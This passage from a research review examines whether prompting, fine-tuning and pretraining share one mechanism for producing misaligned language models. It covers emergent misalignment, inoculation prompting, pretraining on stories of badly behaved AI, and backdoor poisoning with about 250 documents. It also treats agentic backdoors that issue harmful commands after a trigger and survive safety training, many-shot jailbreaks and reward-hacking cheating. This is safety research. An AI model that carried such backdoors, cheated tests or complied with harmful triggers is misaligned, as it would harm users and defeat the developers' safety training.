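Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly parallel misalignment directions. Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had similar formats. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. If fine-tuning runs on the same model don't always share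 a direction, we can't assume that a prompt and a fine-tuning run do.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they found the five attention heads that moved the activations most towards misalignment. Three of the five were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's five heads with those of the original model.

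| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned version of the model to another, the copies had 59 to 119 per cent of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

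This is good causal evidence for overlap among fine-tuned models, though it comes from nine test questions and one small model. All three datasets also consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found similar directions. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test prompts. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by pruning certain weights, but those experiments also looked at misalignment that appears after fine-tuning.

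Su and colleagues proposed a more general idea in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (January 2026). The title suggests that the hidden property a model infers is the assistant's character, which makes the idea a version of the Bayesian account. The idea would imply causal overlap only if a prompt and training changed the same internal representation of character.

Liu and colleagues tried to find such a representation for prompts in gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They computed a direction in the model's activations that separated prompts containing both harmful advice and an instruction to continue it from prompts with other combinations of advice and instruction. The direction also separated new prompts, including prompts about sports when it was computed from prompts about finance. But subtracting it from the activations reduced misaligned answers no more reliably than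 subtracting control directions. The direction correlates with the behaviour, but there is no good evidence that it causes it.

None of these experiments changes the same component in both a prompted and a fine-tuned model. Such an experiment is difficult partly because the prompt effect is strongest in Gemini and Grok, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect, and hardly appears in the Qwen2.5 models, which are popular for fine-tuning experiments. gpt-oss-20B might be a suitable compromise, since about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was prompted to continue the bad advice.

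### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can also change what a model learns from training. Two groups reported this in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Normally, the model learns both habits. When they added an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish to every training example, and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

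The same method reduced emergent misalignment. A model was trained on insecure code with a system prompt describing it as a malicious assistant. When tested without this prompt, it was much less misaligned than a model trained in the usual way, though it still wrote insecure code. The same instruction worked for two other datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music, which are not harmful in themselves.

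The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the bookshop wants its assistant to write short catalogue entries, but the only examples it has are both short and rude. Let the log-odds of a rude entry be

$$z=w+s$$

where $w$ is the assistant's general tendency to be rude and $s$ is the effect of any instruction. The tendency starts at −3, a probability of 0.05. With a learning rate of 1, each gradient step on a rude example raises $w$ by $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of rudeness.

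Without an instruction, ten training steps raise $w$ from −3 to 1.83, and the assistant is then rude 86 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that an instruction to be rude adds 6 to $z$ throughout training. The probability of rudeness starts at 0.95, so the steps are tiny, and ten of them raise $w$ only to −2.60. When the bookshop removes the instruction, the assistant is rude 7 per cent of the time. The assistant can still learn to write short entries, because the instruction doesn't make those more likely.

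In this example, the more the prompt contributes to the behaviour, the less training has to contribute. The two could still work in different ways, because the size of each training step depends only on the probability of the output, and the instruction could raise that probability through completely different parts of the model from those that training changes.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether instructions that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training protect better against learning it. The correlations between elicitation and protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction's meaning matters too. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flawed code gave no protection. In another test, they used a prompt that made sense only if the model knew an invented fact, and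 it worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

Some results don't fit the simple explanation as well. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B on programming answers that passed the visible test by cheating. Their instructions reduced the cheating the model learned, even though none of them had made the original model cheat. For emergent misalignment, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted traits before training. These results may not refute the explanation, since a sample can miss a large increase in a rare response.

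Wichers and colleagues also used a single demonstration of cheating in place of an instruction. The demonstration was one of the best inoculations for Qwen and also worked well for Mixtral, another open model, although it hadn't made Mixtral cheat. An example in the prompt can therefore reduce what a model learns from similar examples in training. This is some of the most direct evidence that the two kinds of example interact. But an instruction can have the same effect, so the result doesn't favour the gradient account in particular.

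Prompts can also counteract the effects of earlier training. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on advice that was sensible in one setting, such as keeping research data. The models then repeated the advice where it was harmful, such as with an app's private user data. Adding between 2 and 32 good demonstrations to the prompt nearly eliminated the problem in most cases.

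Inoculation makes a model less misaligned by default, but Tan and colleagues found that some test-time prompts still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, including one that merely described the model as writing insecure code. The models seem to have learned the bad behaviour but tied it to certain contexts. Prompts also brought out misalignment in models trained on insecure code with a legitimate purpose, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this framing is itself a kind of inoculation. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

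### How far to trust a misalignment rate

Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment is fragile. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

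The length difference undermines claims about how easily training can reverse misalignment, but it doesn't explain the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Earlier work had found that the weights changed direction suddenly as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, after about 200 steps, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, so they couldn't confirm it as a sign that misalignment was starting.

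Models with the same misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They scored each change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The usual misalignment rate, based on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, tracked the average change well, with a correlation of 0.84, but was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

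Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions across the eight models, but discrimination still rose by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

These results make it harder to establish that prompting and fine-tuning produce the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues reported a single rate of misaligned answers for each prompt, and Li and colleagues used a single score for how malicious an answer was. If a prompt and a training run each made 30 per cent of a model's answers misaligned, one mostly through deception and the other mostly through discrimination, neither measure would show the difference.

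## What pretraining contributes

Every attack described so far starts from a model already pretrained on an enormous amount of text. The argument's fourth premise treats that pretraining as the slowest version of the same failure. But a model fresh from pretraining, usually called a base model, has no refusals to lose. If the bookshop's base model continues a question about the ending with the murderer's name, it is continuing the text as it was trained to do.

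A pretraining failure is a fault in the finished assistant that comes from its pretraining data. If the model had been pretrained on different data and then given the same later training, the assistant would not have the fault. Such faults can arise in at least three ways. The model may learn harmful behaviour from ordinary text, an attacker may plant documents in the data, or the data may contain so much text written by other models that quality declines.

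### Reading about badly behaved AI

The web contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on such stories are more likely to behave like the AIs in them. The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were for midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with better data.

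The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI one aligned and one misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had generated synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which included safety examples. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant.

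| Pretraining data | Matched questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Matched questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect. It mostly persisted through later training and extended to the textbook questions. By the definition above, the model trained on ordinary text has a pretraining failure, because different data would have produced a better assistant.

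The documents about badly behaved AI had a more puzzling effect. They made the base model slightly worse on the matched questions, but after later training it was less misaligned than the model pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added such documents only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, much of the misalignment remained after later training. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 67 to 47 per cent in the midtraining model and from 74 to 48 per cent in the extra-stage model.

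Yet they were trained on only about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model trained on them throughout. If the harm from bad pretraining built up slowly with each bad example, the larger amount should have done more harm. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, though, so chance may explain some of this result.

They also report that documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. If pretraining and narrow fine-tuning changed the same quantity, a better starting point should help at least a little.

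The effect also seems to be narrow. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training. The good and bad documents still had the expected effects on the original questions, but these effects were smaller. In realistic tests of the model as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly whether it was trained on the good documents, the bad documents or neither.

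In tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on either kind of document was at least as well aligned as the baseline. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If so, a model learns something very different from a document about misbehaviour than from a demonstration of it.

### Values without refusals

Another experiment separates what a model learns in pretraining from its refusals. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment judged its document by a written set of values. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining.

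The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. Timing mattered much less for jailbreaks, where midtraining alone gave equal or better protection.

Minder and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from the activations. All the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, but those trained on the comments from the start still did better on the dilemmas. The same happened after further training on chemistry teaching material. In one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model.

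The values weakened in both tests, so they depend on at least some of what supports refusal. But removing the refusal direction, an intervention inside the model, affected refusals much more than it affected the advantage from early pretraining. This is some of the better evidence that bad values from pretraining and lost refusals are different faults. It comes from small models, though, and Minder and colleagues inferred values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, not from text the models wrote.

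The two studies found different effects of timing. In Tice and colleagues' work, documents about good behaviour had most of their effect when added at the end, whereas in Minder and colleagues' work, comments added late did not change the models' values. The studies used different texts and tests, so their results do not yet establish a general rule about how early a model must read something.

### Planted documents

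An attacker can also poison pretraining data by adding documents that create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. In the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

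A small model of a backdoor makes this less surprising. Let the log-odds of the bad behaviour be

$$z=w+vs$$

where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The gradient for $v$ is proportional to $s$, so a clean document leaves $v$ exactly where it was. A billion clean documents would do the same. Only the poisoned documents change $v$, which makes their number matter and their percentage irrelevant. The general tendency $w$ is different, because every document can move it up or down.

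Real models don't store a trigger in a separate weight, so clean training can have some effect on it. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, the success rate depended mainly on that number, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This match in behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning is probably the strongest evidence here for treating them as one process. Prompts may not follow the same rule. In Dai and Patel's tests, adding harmless demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones halved Gemma's odds of complying, though those prompts had no trigger.

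### Whether poisoning survives safety training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier work that did such a test, with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned. Backdoors that caused gibberish, false beliefs or leaking of the prompt's contents measurably survived supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The backdoor most like a jailbreak, which made the model comply with harmful requests, survived less well.

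In the more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining persists in a working agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to train them to carry out tasks on a computer. They measured how often a model given the trigger issued a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective of two triggers, the final rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 for the middle one and 92.7 for the largest, which had 4 billion weights. With the other trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command.

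The backdoor hardly showed in the base models. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. After this stage, the rate in the largest model was 92.0 per cent, and neither preference optimisation nor reinforcement learning reduced it noticeably. Here, clean fine-tuning gave the model the skill it needed to express the fault from pretraining and didn't counteract that fault. It is hard to describe this as the same process running at two speeds.

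### Training on model output

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and accuracy when each generation of models trains on text generated by the previous one. Rare patterns disappear first. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse* (2025), Ott links model collapse to in-context learning and uses "context collapse" to mean a similar decline within one long response, especially during step-by-step reasoning.

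The analogy has something to it, since in both cases a model's output becomes its input. A version of the bookshop shows how the loop causes collapse. Suppose the assistant gives away the ending in half of its answers. Each week the owner takes ten of its answers at random and trains a replacement to give spoilers at exactly the rate found in those ten. If the rate is $p$, let $p(1-p)$ measure variety, which is 0.25 for an even mix and zero when every answer is of the same kind. On average, each replacement keeps nine tenths of the variety:

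$$0.25\times0.9^{20}\approx0.03$$

After 20 weeks little variety remains, and eventually the assistant either always gives spoilers or never does. Nobody chose this outcome, and the average spoiler rate across many such bookshops would still be one half.

A context differs from a series of retrained models because it keeps the earlier text. The Bayesian learner from earlier starts with every rate of compliance equally probable. If it reads its own answers instead of someone else's, each answer shifts its next prediction by less as the text grows. Its average variety falls from 0.25 to about 0.17 and then levels off. Ott proves something similar for simple statistical models, which collapse unless the data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the training set. By that result, a context that keeps all its text should be better protected than a series of retrained models. Long responses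 may still deteriorate for other reasons.

The comparison also doesn't support the argument for a single mechanism. In the bookshop, collapse comes from repeated sampling and would occur with any method of estimating a rate, with or without gradient descent. Ott therefore analyses in-context learning as a form of gradient descent but uses the theory of random walks for model collapse. A many-shot jailbreak or a fine-tuning attack doesn't need a loop of repeated sampling, because the attacker supplies the examples. Of the failures described earlier, the most similar to context collapse is the reasoning model whose own output led it to comply, one sentence at a time.

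### What the earlier activations predict

If pretraining contributes to later failures, a model's activations before fine-tuning might help predict them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on each test question before narrow fine-tuning. They then fitted a simple linear predictor to estimate from these activations how misaligned the model's answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in misalignment between questions.

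The method predicts which questions will get bad answers from a model, but it doesn't predict which models will go bad. Activations from the instruction-tuned model also worked for making these predictions, so the information isn't unique to the pretrained model. Some of it may just be the question's subject, if questions about dangerous topics tend to get worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the harmlessness scores of the pretrained and misaligned models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.3 across questions. The pretrained model's scores therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in the misaligned models' scores, so narrow fine-tuning does more than return a model to its pretrained behaviour. The pattern of bad answers also depended on the narrow dataset used for fine-tuning.

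### The same examples after different reading

An untrained network couldn't be jailbroken with 256 demonstrations, because it can't learn in context, and fine-tuning it on ten examples wouldn't produce competent harmful answers. Both attacks need knowledge and concepts from pretraining, even if later stages reorganise them, as pruning suggests for harmful answers in OLMo 3. Pretraining is therefore a precondition of the other failures, but it could also be the same process happening more slowly. It is more useful to ask how models pretrained on different data respond to the same examples.

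Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained two copies of a model to do an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. One copy first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and the other on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same crew. When the two conflicted in the test, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the most profitable crew 92 per cent of the time.

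The models were fine-tuned on identical examples, so the documents they had been trained on earlier determined which of two lessons they learned. If the earlier training had worked like a slow version of fine-tuning, it would only have added to the effect of the examples. Anthropic found a related benefit when it trained models on 41 million tokens of documents before alignment training. Across alignment training sets of 1,250 to 80,000 examples, these models took fewer misaligned actions than models trained only on the examples.

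The documents' influence was easy to override. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The reverse change lowered the second copy's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent. The documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the 164 examples. However, the first copy still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

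The Bayesian account explains this well. An example that fits both motives equally has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the choice to the prior, while a few unambiguous examples can outweigh the prior. But the 164 examples were also requests and responses on the same task as the test, while the documents didn't use that format. Pretraining effects can last longer in other settings. Baines and colleagues report that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements from documents about a model's constitution can survive later reinforcement learning.

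Premise 4 is therefore true but not enough to support the argument. Pretraining is gradient descent, and for backdoors it even follows the same counting rule as fine-tuning. But the effect of bad pretraining data depends on later training, which can reverse it, override it or bring it out.

### Counting examples

We can't tell from the reported amounts how many pretraining documents equal one demonstration. This should be possible if pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting are one process at three timescales, with pretraining the slowest and prompting the fastest.

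| Stage | Amount | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 256 demonstrations | Consistently got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 | Anil and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | 10 examples | Raised Llama 2's share of maximally harmful answers from 0.3% to 50% | Qi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | 164 conflicting examples among 8,192 | Cut charter-following from 90% to 13% | Baines and colleagues |
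| Midtraining | 190 million tokens | Decided what ambiguous examples taught | Baines and colleagues |
| Pretraining, poisoned | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues |
| Pretraining, synthetic documents | About 5.5 billion tokens | Cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% | Tice and colleagues |

Some of the effects in the table are much easier to produce than others. A backdoor needs only a link between a trigger and a response, and clean text rarely interferes with that link. Text meant to change how a model expects AI systems to behave has to compete with everything else in the training data about them. Even within fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the intended effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to make models comply with over 90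 per cent of harmful requests that contained a trigger, while still refusing nearly all harmful requests without one.

The amounts also differ in how close they are to the minimum needed. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few, so the threshold for their backdoor lies between 100 and 250. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens and did not look for the smallest amount that would work. A tenth as many, added at the end, reduced the base model's misalignment even further.

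Individual examples can also differ in how much they change the model. The size of a training step depends on the learning rate, which can be thousands of times lower in later stages than in pretraining. Fine-tuning also usually makes several passes through its examples, two to four in Baines and colleagues' case. A prompt has no adjustable learning rate, and the model reads each demonstration once.

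To compare the stages on one scale, researchers would have to choose one behaviour in one model family and measure how much of each kind of data it takes to shift the behaviour's log-odds by the same amount. The relative amounts might still change with the order of training. Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining left the finished model better than the baseline, while training on them at the end left it worse, so even the direction of the effect on that behaviour depends on timing.
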